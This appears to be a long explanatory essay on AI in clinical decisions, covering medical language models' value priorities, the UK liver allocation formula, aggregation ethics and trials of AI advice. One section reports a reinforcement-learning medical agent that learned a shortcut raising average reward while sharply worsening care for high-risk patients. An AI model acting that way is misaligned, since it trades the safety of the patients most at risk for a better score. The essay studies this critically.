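The model didn't necessarily malfunction when it changed its answer. It had been told to take different points of view, and a human doctor employed by an insurer might well argue differently from one employed by the parents. Both answers can also be medically defensible, because the evidence doesn't determine how much 2 cm is worth to a boy of 14. But the family might see the recommendation without the instruction behind it. They would reasonably read "treatment is not indicated" as a medical finding, when it may have followed from the insurer's instruction.

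Other people influence the answer before the insurer does, including those who rate the model's answers during training. Yu and colleagues report that about 40 contractors did this work for InstructGPT, one of GPT-4's predecessors.

Letting all the interested parties vote wouldn't necessarily produce a sound objective. Suppose one person ranks surgery first, then medication, then monitoring. A second prefers medication, then monitoring, then surgery, and a third prefers monitoring, then surgery, then medication. By two votes to one, surgery beats medication, medication beats monitoring, and monitoring beats surgery. The votes therefore give the system no consistent ranking to follow, even though each person's own ranking is consistent.

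### The values in medical language models

Nobody writes an explicit objective for most language models, so researchers try to infer the models' priorities from their choices. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) compares the choices of 12 models and 25 American physicians in 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. One is whether to keep a psychiatric patient in hospital against his will. Physicians labelled whether each option promoted or violated four values: autonomy, the patient's benefit, avoiding harm, and justice. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate how much weight each decision-maker gave each value.

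The physicians often disagreed. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option won more than 70% of their votes. Each model answered every case ten times, and a typical model gave the same answer at least nine times in about 82% of cases, including cases that split the doctors. This consistency becomes a concern when a single model advises a whole health system. One doctor asked ten times might also repeat herself, but patients can ask another doctor for a second opinion, while they may meet the same model everywhere.

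Eight of the 12 models had priorities within the physicians' range. The other four (GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity Sonar Pro) gave autonomy between 6% and 13% of the total weight, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group. The exact weights are uncertain, because when other physicians relabelled the options, the full ranking of the four values stayed the same for only two of the 12 models. The models furthest from the original physicians were still mostly the same. The original physicians were also volunteers, mainly from academic hospitals.

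Other studies reach different conclusions. *PrinciplismQA* (2025), a test of medical ethics, found that models were weakest on the patient's benefit and often put autonomy or fairness ahead of the best medical result. Further training on medical material helped. In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026), by Zhao, Han and colleagues, 11 models chose between two actions in 208 rare-disease cases. All of them chose justice most often, in 57% to 70% of the cases where it was an option. They usually took justice to mean sharing resources equally, and less often helping the patients in greatest need. These tests used different cases, so a model's apparent values may partly reflect the questions.

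The rare-disease study also found that the odds of models choosing the option that respected autonomy were nearly six times as high when the decision-maker was an individual rather than a committee. But the researchers didn't change only the decision-maker between cases, and committees mostly appeared in cases about scarce resources. The growth-hormone example is only one case, but it is better evidence that the decision-maker's role matters, because the boy's condition stayed the same.

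Models also differ in how much treatment they recommend when nobody mentions the patient's wishes. In a small pilot reported in *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026), four models scored their own recommendations from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive). GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2. A hospital's choice of model could therefore make its care more aggressive, even if nobody regarded the purchase as a medical decision. The pilot used only two patient cases and no clinician checked the scores, so it can't rank the models, but it does give hospitals a reason to test them before buying.

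Showing a model examples of good decisions may not bring its own decisions closer to them. In 2024 Isaac Kohane, a biomedical informatics researcher at Harvard, decided which patient should come first in 200 simulated pairs and compared his choices with those of three models. Harvard Magazine reports that after being shown examples of his decisions, GPT-4 agreed with him more often but Claude agreed less often. Those models are now old, and Kohane was the only judge, but a hospital that adjusts a model this way should check that the model's advice changed as intended.

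A group of clinicians and researchers has proposed "Values In the Model" labels, similar to nutrition labels on food, to disclose such tendencies. The labels would help hospitals compare products, but a single label could mislead. In Basu's pilot, GPT-5.2 scored 4 for the heart patient and 3 for the cancer patient. An insurer's instructions could also change the model's answers after the label was printed.

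Different people have a claim to choose different parts of the objective. The patient has the best claim to weigh length of life against quality when the choice affects only her. When patients compete for the same operating slots, a public body should set the weights openly, since each patient has a stake in the result. An insurer may decide what it will pay for, but only in a separate step and under its own name. The boy's parents could then tell whether a doctor thought the injections wouldn't help or the insurer thought they cost too much.

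## Can a rule that is best for patients overall wrong some of them?

The policy that prevents the most deaths can be worse for some patients, even if everyone agrees that preventing deaths is the goal. Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 people with the same infection, and its software proposes a new treatment policy.

| Patients | Deaths under the old policy | Deaths under the new policy |
|---|---|---|
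| 900 at low risk | 18 (2%) | 9 (1%) |
| 100 at high risk | 10 (10%) | 15 (15%) |
| All 1,000 | 28 | 24 |

The new policy prevents four deaths overall, but it raises a high-risk patient's chance of dying from 10% to 15%. She might reasonably ask why she should face more danger so that healthier people can be slightly safer.

The hospital should first check whether it needs one policy for everyone. If the software can tell who is at high risk and both treatments are available, it can give the old treatment to the 100 high-risk patients and the new one to the other 900. Only 19 people would die. Even someone who cares only about total deaths should then agree with the high-risk patients, because the proposal wasn't the best policy available.

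The conflict is harder to avoid when the records do not show which patients are at high risk, because the policy then has to treat all patients alike. It is also harder to avoid when the groups compete for something scarce, for example if the new policy moves nurses from the high-risk ward to the low-risk one. Donated organs are the clearest case of competition, and since 2018 a formula has ranked many of the people waiting for a liver in the United Kingdom.

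### How the liver score works

NHS Blood and Transplant's *Liver transplantation report* for 2024/25 counts 781 patients on the UK waiting list. According to the British Liver Trust, a charity, the health service considered giving each liver to the sickest patient (need), to the patient who would live longest afterwards (utility), or to the patient who would gain the most extra life from it (benefit). *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* describes a simulation in which allocating livers by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and produced the most years of life.

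The service adopted it in March 2018 for livers from donors who had died of a brain injury. Some patients, including those whose livers have suddenly failed, still come first. For most other adults, a program calculates a Transplant Benefit Score each time a liver becomes available:

$$\text{score} = \int_0^5 S_{\text{with}}(t)\,dt - \int_0^5 S_{\text{without}}(t)\,dt$$

Here *S*(*t*) is the patient's predicted chance of being alive *t* years from now, with this liver or without a transplant. Each integral is the number of years the patient can expect to live out of the next five. A patient who can expect 4.3 of those years with the liver and 2.0 without it scores 2.3.

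The predictions use 16 facts about the patient, such as age, blood results and the size of any tumour, and six about the donor, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025). The patient with the highest score gets the first offer. The surgeon can decline the liver for that patient, perhaps because it is damaged, but can't give it to another of her patients. An autonomous system therefore chooses the patient, although its formula is much simpler than a policy learned by reinforcement learning.

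### Why younger patients can lose out

The formula covers only five years because the service lacked longer-term data when it designed the scheme. Suppose the man who scores 2.3 is 62 and is competing with a 30-year-old woman. She can expect to live 4.6 of the next five years with the liver and 3.5 without it, so she scores 1.1 and he gets the liver. Over a whole lifetime, though, the transplant might give her 25 extra years and him 12.

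The score counts at most five years of life with a new liver, and doctors list only patients they expect to live about that long after a transplant. Most patients therefore have similar values for expected survival with a transplant, and their ranking depends largely on how soon they would die without one. Younger people often survive longer with a failing liver, which lowers their scores.

In 2024 Attia, Webb and colleagues used the records of patients assessed at Edinburgh's transplant unit to model the effect of age, and found that predicted benefit rose as patients got older. A passage quoted in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by patient charities, says that older patients who were too well to qualify for the waiting list could have a higher predicted benefit than many younger patients with severe disease. A ranking that puts someone who doesn't yet need a transplant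 above someone who urgently does is hard to defend on any of the three goals.

Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, went further, claiming that nobody under 45, however ill, can score high enough to get priority (quoted in AI Snake Oil's *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*). The Edinburgh model supports a weaker version of this claim, since older patients in it outranked many younger ones, but not all.

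A longer horizon would help some younger patients more than others. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compared people who did and didn't receive a transplant over a longer period. The survival gain was 6.4 years for patients aged 30 to 49 and 6.3 years for those aged 50 to 69, but only 4.9 years for those aged 18 to 29 and 3.7 years for those aged 70 or over. These figures also cover a limited period, so they probably understate the gain most for the youngest patients, who have the most life left. The comparison may also be confounded, because doctors don't choose transplant patients at random.

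Waiting times are weaker evidence of unfairness than they seem. TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm* repeats a BBC report that younger patients wait 156 days longer on average than those over 60. But agediscrimination.info's *Algorithmic bias age discrimination contributing to liver transplant waiting times* acknowledges that younger patients already waited longer before the formula was introduced in 2018. A longer wait is also less dangerous for patients who are less likely to die during it. Attia, Webb and colleagues noted that death rates became equal across age groups after the formula's introduction. Livers that would have gone to younger patients went to older ones, who had previously been in greater danger.

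The formula also leaves out what the wait is like. One patient told the charities about being able to do nothing but nap on the sofa by the second year, and another, who received a liver at 27, had planned suicide. The score measures only survival, so living through these years even reduces the predicted benefit of a transplant.

### Patients with liver cancer

The formula has separate parts for patients with hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common cancer that starts in the liver. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) criticised some of the scores and called for more transparency. According to the charities' statement, the service later adjusted the formula because of an "unintended consequence" for patients with this cancer.

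Accurate predictions could also put them at a disadvantage. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* found that people with this cancer live longer after a transplant, but that patients without it would often gain more because their livers are failing. A man with a small tumour and a fairly healthy liver may therefore keep waiting while sicker patients receive transplants, until his cancer has spread too far for a transplant to cure it.

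A formula may give cancer patients low scores because it underestimates what they would gain from a transplant. Correcting it should then help them and increase the total benefit. But if they really would gain less, giving them more livers would reduce the total benefit, and the transplant service would need a reason other than efficiency to do so. A patient who sees only a low score can't tell which of these explains it.

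### What the formula achieved, and what may replace it

In a BBC report quoted by the blog Super Punch (2024), the transplant service answered the complaint about age by saying that difficult decisions have to be made and that the system is saving lives. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, an evaluation of the system's first two years, provides some evidence that it saves lives. It found that fewer people died on the waiting list and that survival after a transplant was no worse.

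Later results are less impressive. Before the scheme, 10–11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then the yearly figure has ranged from 6% to 12%, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. One-year survival after a transplant hasn't changed significantly. The pandemic disrupted several of these years, and there was no comparison group, so these figures may understate or overstate the formula's effect. They also can't show whether it met its larger aim of increasing total years of life, because that depends on how long patients live after the first year.

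The service updated the formula's estimates in October 2022. In May 2023 it stopped factoring in whether a patient without cancer was in hospital. In April 2025 the charities were still asking whether the adjustment for cancer patients had worked.

A full review followed. PSC Support's *NLOS: Our Response to the Review* describes a draft from September 2025. The charity represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that often begins in early adulthood. It says the draft recommended a score based on need that included quality-of-life measures and gave extra points to groups it would otherwise disadvantage. The draft also recommended that age no longer count without adjustment and that patients be able to appeal. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, reported that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe, one of the critics of the implausible scores, would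 help lead its implementation.

The proposed change moves away from maximising benefit, but it may not lose many years of life, because a five-year limit had already made the formula depend heavily on need. A simpler score would also be easier for patients to check. Younger patients still have reason to be cautious. If need means the risk of dying soon, a score based on need could rank them low for the same reason as before, so measures of quality of life would have to count for a lot.

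### An agent that improved on average

Training can create a similar problem even when nobody competes for an organ. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, trained MedGemma, a small medical language model, on three simulated tasks: reviewing prescription renewals, assessing chest or abdominal pain, and adjusting treatment to prevent blood clots. The model starts with an incomplete case. It can ask about one finding at a time, such as poor kidney function, and must then choose an action. Its reward is

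$$R = U(\mu, a) - 0.03\,n$$

where *U* is the value of action *a* for a patient whose hidden condition is μ, and *n* is the number of questions. Each question costs a little, so the model has a reason to stop asking when more information is unlikely to change its decision. The researchers trained it on 300 cases per task and tested it on 60 new ones.

| Task | Result | Before training | After training |
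|---|---|---|---|
| Chest or abdominal pain | Average reward, all cases | 0.251 | 0.285 |
| | Average reward, high-risk cases | 0.160 | 0.098 |
| | Questions per case | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Prescription renewal | Average reward, all cases | 0.318 | 0.431 |
| | Average reward, high-risk cases | 0.195 | 0.032 |
| | Questions per case | 2.8 | 1.3 |

For renewals, the "before" figures describe a model that had already learned from examples of careful questioning. Reinforcement learning then made its questioning much less careful. In one emergency case of abdominal pain, the trained model most often asked one question and admitted the patient to hospital, for a reward of 0.17. The best possible policy, which the researchers could calculate exactly, asked four questions and started emergency treatment, for a reward of 0.83.

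The evidence about high-risk patients is limited. Only two of the 60 pain cases and seven of the 60 renewal cases were high-risk, and the renewal result comes from a single training run. In the third task, patients at high risk of a clot did better after training. The experiment shows that a rising average can hide a serious decline, but not how often this happens.

A better average didn't require the decline in the pain task, either. The best policy for the average asked about 3.9 questions per case, more than twice as many as the trained model. In training, the model had learned a shortcut that worked on common cases but fell well short of the best policy. As with the 900 and the 100, someone who cared only about the total should have rejected the result.

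Murphy and Saenz also tried to correct it by giving extra credit during training for questions that reduced uncertainty. The average for the pain task rose to 0.313, and the high-risk result recovered to 0.157. Another version, which trained questioning separately from deciding, reached 0.248 on high-risk cases at its best point, but it asked 4.4 questions per case and kept questioning people who had nothing seriously wrong. By the end of training, it had lost its advantage on high-risk cases but still asked the extra questions.

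### The case for the greatest total benefit

Utilitarians hold that the right policy is the one that produces the most benefit, whoever receives it. They argue that rejecting the new policy would mean four more deaths overall among the hospital's 1,000 patients, and that the nine people the policy would save have as much to lose as anyone in the high-risk group. On this view, giving extra weight to the five additional high-risk deaths because they are easier to point to would be unfair to those nine.

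They can also appeal to what patients would choose in advance. Someone who doesn't know which group she will be in has a 90% chance of being at low risk. Her overall chance of dying is 2.8% under the old policy and 2.4% under the new one, so she should prefer the new one. This is a strong argument for a policy adopted before anyone falls ill, if the illness could affect anyone. It is much weaker for a person born with a condition that puts her in the group that does worse under the new policy. Sarah Meredith, the 31-year-old whose case drew attention to the liver formula, has cystic fibrosis, so she never had the same chance as others of benefiting from it.

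Scarce organs are the strongest case for this view, because every possible rule leaves somebody without a liver. But *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* points out that it is hard to predict confidently who will survive longest after a transplant. If two patients' scores differ by less than the error in the predictions, a lottery between them would give both a chance and produce almost as much total benefit as choosing the higher score.

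When treatment isn't scarce, the choice that is best for patients overall conflicts with one patient's interests mainly when her treatment affects other people. For example, a doctor may refuse antibiotics for a mild infection partly because overuse breeds resistant bacteria that could kill someone else.

### Objections to adding people together

John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons", and Thomas Nagel made a similar argument. A person can sensibly accept a painful operation now in return for healthier years later, because the same person gets the benefit. But the five high-risk patients who die under the new policy get nothing in return when nine other people live.

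This objection is a good reason to look at who loses, but it doesn't settle what to do when someone has to lose. The woman of 30 who doesn't get a liver can make it, and so could the man of 62 if she got the liver instead. The objection is much stronger when both treatments are available. If the software can identify a high-risk patient and still gives her the more dangerous treatment, it sacrifices her without helping anyone.

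John Taurek took a more radical position in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). He imagined having enough of a drug to save either one person who needs all of it or five people who need a fifth each, and said he would toss a coin. He reasoned that this would give each person an equal chance of survival, and that no single person suffers all five deaths.

Transplant surgeons face something close to Taurek's example, since they can sometimes divide a liver between a small child and an adult. British policy requires them to divide it if a suitable child is waiting, even if another adult needs the whole organ. Taurek would presumably give that adult an even chance against the other two. Few people would accept this if they thought about the extra death, and his view would also give us no reason to prefer a treatment policy that kills 24 people to one that kills 28 different people.

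T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) offers a more plausible limit. He compares the strongest objections that individuals could make to a policy, instead of adding up everyone's gains and losses. Many small benefits can't justify a grave harm to one person, but when the harms are equally serious, it can be right to protect the larger number of people. On this view, the trained model's behaviour in the renewal task is clearly wrong if it spares many patients a question or two but misses an emergency in a few.

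The hospital's policy is harder for Scanlon's approach to judge. If we compare deaths, each is an equal harm, so the nine prevented outweigh the five added. If we compare risks, each low-risk patient's chance of survival rises by one percentage point and each high-risk patient's falls by five, so a high-risk patient has the strongest objection. Comparing risks seems better when the software can identify high-risk patients, because the hospital then has to justify the policy to people who can see that it is bad for them. When nobody can tell which patients are at high risk, they all face the same average risk, and the new policy lowers it for everyone.

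### Who is worst off?

Another view, which Derek Parfit called the priority view, gives extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off. Rawls's principle, by contrast, puts the worst-off group first, and he intended it for a society's basic institutions, not hospital wards. The priority view would favour the 100 high-risk patients, although a large enough gain for the other 900 could still outweigh their loss.

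In the liver case, it is hard to decide who is worse off. The man of 62 is closer to death, so giving priority to the sickest favours him. The woman of 30 has had less than half as much life, and if she dies now she will never reach the age at which the formula would have favoured her. She should therefore get the liver if priority goes to those who have had the least life. Her claim seems stronger if both will otherwise die within months, but if she can safely wait two years and he can't, giving him this liver and her a later one could save both.

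### The duty to an individual patient

Doctors usually aren't supposed to make these trade-offs when treating a patient. In the Declaration of Geneva, a modern version of the Hippocratic oath, they promise that "the health and well-being of my patient will be my first consideration". A patient who suspected her doctor of weighing her life against a stranger's would have good reason to hide information or look for another doctor.

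The British scheme partly protects this duty by dividing the work. A public body ranks the patients, and the surgeon decides only whether the liver on offer is good enough for the person named, so she never has to tell one of her own patients that she chose another. When a liver comes from a donor whose heart has stopped, the local transplant centre usually selects the recipient. PSC Support calls these livers a lifeline for some of its members, since doctors can use them to help patients the formula has not selected. This discretion corrects some of the formula's mistakes, but it also makes a patient's chances depend partly on which centre she attends.

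A system that chooses an ordinary treatment is in the surgeon's position, not the public body's. If it replaces a doctor whose patient could expect undivided loyalty, it should choose what is best for that patient, within any limits the health service has openly set for everyone. A right to refuse treatment is no substitute, because it doesn't help a patient who never learns that a better treatment was available, or one who is never allocated a liver under the formula.

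### Protecting the group that loses

Developers can include protection for particular groups in the objective a system maximises. Suppose again that the 900 and the 100 compete for the same nurses, and the hospital can choose among four policies.

| Policy | Low-risk deaths | High-risk deaths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 18 | 10 | 28 |
| New | 9 | 15 | 24 |
| Compromise | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| High-risk first | 22 | 7 | 29 |

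A floor forbids any policy that makes a group worse off than it was before. If *V* is a policy's average benefit, *g* is a group and π₀ is the old policy, the system solves

$$\max_{\pi} V(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_g(\pi) \ge V_g(\pi_0) \ \text{for every group } g$$

This selects the compromise, which results in one more death than the new policy but three fewer than the old one. Its weakness is that it uses existing care as the standard, so if the old policy neglected a group, the floor allows that neglect to continue.

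Weighted benefit counts some people's outcomes more heavily. If each high-risk death counts as 1.5 deaths, the new policy results in 31.5 weighted deaths and the compromise in 30, so the system picks the compromise. It would do the same with any weight between 1.2 and about 2.3, and would pick the fourth policy with a higher one. Setting a weight at least makes the trade-off explicit, because somebody has to state how many low-risk deaths they would accept to prevent one high-risk death.

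The third method maximises the result for whichever group does worst. Machine-learning researchers use a version of it called group distributionally robust optimisation. Here it selects the policy that puts high-risk patients first, because their death rate falls to 7%. But 29 people die, five more than under the new policy and one more than if the hospital had changed nothing. The method can be especially wasteful when the worst-off group is very ill and treatment barely helps, because a tiny improvement for that group outweighs large losses for other patients.

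The liver scheme already reserves some organs for patients whom its score would serve badly. These patients need a transplant for reasons that a prediction of survival doesn't capture, such as unbearable itching. When a liver reaches the main adult list, the program has a 10% chance of offering it to this group, which it ranks by waiting time. In the scheme's first 90 months, 209 of these patients received a liver that way. The reserve probably reduces the total years of life gained, since many of those livers could have gone to people in more immediate danger, but without it this group might wait indefinitely.

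For the hospital, a floor is the most reasonable of the three, provided that the old care was acceptable. It addresses high-risk patients' complaint and gives up only one of the four lives that the new policy would save. But it would be hard to enforce. If the true death rate among 100 high-risk patients stayed at 10%, 15 or more would still die about 7% of the time, so one bad year wouldn't prove that the policy had harmed them. The hospital would have to combine several years of results or share data with other hospitals. It would also have to choose the groups before seeing the results, because if it compared enough groups, some would appear to have done worse by chance.

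## Do patients fare better when AI advises or decides?

Randomised trials suggest that patients can benefit when AI warns doctors about a danger they may have missed or decides which scans need a second reader. There is little evidence so far that patients end up healthier when a language model advises on their treatment, and none of the trials described below let such a model choose the treatment.

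Most studies don't measure patients' health. The cheapest ones score answers to written cases, and others ask experts to judge the care patients received in real clinics. Studies that count deaths, complications or recoveries are rare because they usually need thousands of patients. A tool can improve scores and expert ratings without clearly improving patients' health, as happened in Nairobi.

### Written cases

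In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues published a randomised study of 50 American doctors, who had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases. Half could consult GPT-4 as well as their normal references. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for the others, and the adjusted difference of two points could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 working alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it (2 to 30), and also scored higher than the doctors it advised.

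The written cases already contained the history, examination findings and test results that a doctor normally has to obtain, and obtaining them is much of the skill of diagnosis. The comparison therefore does not establish that the doctors were holding the software back.

Goh's team published a second study in 2025, on treatment and other management decisions, with 92 doctors and five cases. This time, doctors who had GPT-4's advice scored 6.5 points higher (2.7 to 10.2) than those who didn't, although they spent about two minutes longer on each case. GPT-4 alone did about as well as the doctors using it.

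Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, because much stronger models have replaced GPT-4. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a harder test in *First, do NOHARM* and have since run it on models from 2026. It uses 100 questions that American doctors sent to specialists, plus 1,000 variants. A panel of 29 doctors rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a urine culture, by how far the benefit outweighed the harm. A model could fail by recommending a dangerous action or omitting a vital one.

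Depending on the model, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm. More than 80% of these errors were omissions. The researchers calculated that giving the patient no care for the problem could cause severe harm in 37% of cases.

On these figures, even the worst model is safer than doing nothing, which supports using AI where there are no doctors. But a doctor had already noticed each of these problems and described it in writing to a colleague. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) notes that evaluations rarely include patients who arrive scared and struggle to explain what is wrong, and an autonomous system would have to handle those patients alone.

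Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study in which 101 doctors each answered six of the cases, two with ordinary references, two with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. The doctors did better when they could use AI but still scored below many AI systems working alone, partly because they left out good advice the model had given them.

In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (November 2026), Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues turned articles from BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for doctors, into 3,200 written cases and compared AI plans with the published recommendations. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash followed the recommendations in 83.1% of cases, or 84.6% when it could search the web and combine several drafts. All the models tested were from Google, and for each one, contraindicated treatments, unsafe doses and missed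 emergencies occurred in under 1% of cases.

Nine primary care doctors then answered 200 of the cases. Their plans followed the recommendations in 50.5% of cases at first, and in 70.0% after they saw an AI plan and revised their own. Their most serious errors fell from 2% of cases to 1%, a difference of only two cases.

The doctors' first score understates their ability. More than half of the cases involved emergency, hospital or specialist care, outside a primary care doctor's normal work. The marking also penalised omissions more than extra tests, which put doctors at a disadvantage because they write short notes and put off less urgent tests, while a model can easily list every test in the textbook. The study had no comparison group of doctors who revised their plans without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look.

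The same study found that models scored about 11 points lower on cases based on international recommendations than on the matching American ones, which is a problem for hospitals outside the United States. The models sometimes used British terms, such as calling 999 for an ambulance, while applying American thresholds for diagnosis or treatment. A British doctor might trust such a plan because its wording was British.

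### Care in real clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its software, AI Consult, uses an OpenAI model to read the clinician's notes during a visit and warn of possible mistakes, and the clinician decides what to do. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied almost 40,000 visits. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had the software. Across Penda's clinics, these reductions would prevent diagnostic errors in about 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in about 29,000.

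These numbers are large, but they depend on judging care from notes. If the software reminds a clinician to write down that a child has no neck stiffness, the record improves even if nobody examined the neck.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 660 patients seen by community health workers at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. The health workers wrote a plan for each patient, received advice from a language model and could then revise the plan. A doctor at the clinic independently examined and treated the same patient, so the model's advice never affected treatment. The doctor then compared the two plans without knowing which was which. Laboratory tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary infections provided a further check.

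After seeing the model's advice, the health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and they reported that it had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits. Academic doctors who later read the notes for 59 selected patients also preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had met the patients saw little difference.

| Who judged the plans | Patients | Plans with an error before AI advice | Change after AI advice (95% interval) |
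|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors at the clinic | 450 | 64.2% | −0.9 points (about −4 to +2) |
| Doctors at the clinic, selected patients | 59 | 93.2% | −3.6 points (about −13 to +6) |
| Academic doctors, same selected patients | 59 | 63.4% | −15.8 points (about −24 to −7) |

It is unclear whether the clinic doctors were right. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the AI suggested extra care. The academic doctors may have understood the long-term risks better, or the clinic doctors may have known which patients were unlikely to keep up more aggressive treatment.

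The laboratory results support the clinic doctors, at least for the conditions tested. After AI advice, health workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections, and they didn't find significantly more patients who had any of the three. Abaluck and colleagues also found that the health workers were barely better than chance at telling which advice would bring their plans closer to the doctor's.

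Google tested its medical chatbot, AMIE, on real patients in Boston but didn't let it treat them. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), AMIE questioned 100 adults by text chat before their urgent primary care appointments and suggested possible diagnoses. Each patient's doctor received a transcript of the chat beforehand. AMIE also wrote a treatment plan, which the researchers kept from both patient and doctor so they could later compare it with the doctor's.

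For the 98 patients who attended their appointments, AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases and ranked it first in 56%. Evaluators who didn't know who had written each plan found no significant difference in safety or appropriateness between AMIE's plans and the doctors', but rated the doctors' plans as more practical (p = 0.003) and more cost-effective (p = 0.004). The comparison was somewhat unfair to AMIE, because the doctors could examine patients and order tests before writing their plans.

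However, the diagnostic result may be too favourable. In the 52 of 98 cases where no test confirmed the diagnosis, the researchers treated a doctor's conclusion as the correct answer. The doctor had often read AMIE's suggestions first, so AMIE may have influenced the answers used to mark it. But AMIE also did well on the 46 diagnoses that a test had confirmed, so this influence probably doesn't explain most of its success.

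A doctor watched every chat and never had to stop one, though doctors stepped in three times to clarify or correct something. With 100 chats, the true rate of conversations that need stopping could still be about 3%. The clinic had already ruled out emergencies, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients and those with mental health problems. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether AMIE helped patients recover faster or avoid complications.

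### What happened to patients in Nairobi

Penda's clinics later hosted a trial to follow up the earlier results. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers, practitioners with three years of medical training, to work with or without AI Consult. The software used GPT-4o to mark each visit green, yellow or red according to how serious a problem it found, and officers could ignore its feedback.

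The researchers then telephoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. They counted a treatment failure if a patient had returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers didn't. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which favours AI but is compatible with no effect.

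The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At the Kawangware clinic, for example, 329 patients saw an officer with AI and only 24 saw one without, while at Pipeline the figures were 90 and 585. If patients at clinics like Kawangware were more likely to have a treatment failure anyway, the raw comparison would make the software look worse than it is. The adjustment is therefore sensible, but the evidence of a benefit is weak because the benefit appears only after adjustment and may still be due to chance. The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

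The effect on serious harm is even less certain. Fourteen patients in the AI group died or went into hospital, against 17 in the other group (adjusted odds ratio 0.77, 0.30 to 1.94). This result is compatible with the AI preventing most of these events or nearly doubling them. The researchers had planned a trial large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, but simulations showed that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions might require more than 100,000 patients.

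Reviewers again judged that care had improved. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating for the treatment plan were 71% higher with AI (25% to 134%). But the use of antibiotics and malaria drugs did not clearly improve, and neither did the treatment of high blood pressure. Antibiotic costs fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the four cents the model cost to run, so a clinic might reasonably keep the software to save money.

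A newer model would probably give better advice, but the quality of the advice may not have been the main limitation. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the red warnings and considered 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Most patients had infections, many of which clear up whatever the clinician does, and Penda's clinics already had regular audits and feedback. The software might achieve more in clinics where care is worse.

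Another study, summarised in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, found harmful AI advice in 7.8% of visits at 16 Kenyan clinics. Clinicians followed it at least partly in 59% of those visits, and later checks found no resulting injuries. This is more reassuring about AI that advises than about AI that decides, because an autonomous system would have acted on all of the harmful advice.

### Alerts and breast screening

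The best evidence that AI can save lives comes from software with a much narrower task. In Taiwan, Chin-Sheng Lin and colleagues (2024) tested a program that reads electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, and estimates the patient's risk of dying. When the risk was high, it alerted the doctor but didn't recommend a treatment. The randomised trial involved 39 doctors and 15,965 patients. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 4.3% in the other group (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99).

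That is about seven fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, a large benefit for a warning message. The benefit was concentrated among patients with high-risk electrocardiograms (hazard ratio 0.69, 0.53 to 0.90), who received more intensive care when their doctors got alerts. This pattern makes the result more believable, since an alert can help only patients who trigger one. But the upper end of the main interval is close to 1, so another trial should confirm the effect before hospitals rely on it. The trial also doesn't show that the software could have chosen the treatments, because doctors chose them.

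TREWS, a sepsis alert from Johns Hopkins University, is better known but has weaker evidence behind it. Roy Adams and colleagues (2022) studied 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals. The software had identified all of them before they received antibiotics. The adjusted death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower (confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did.

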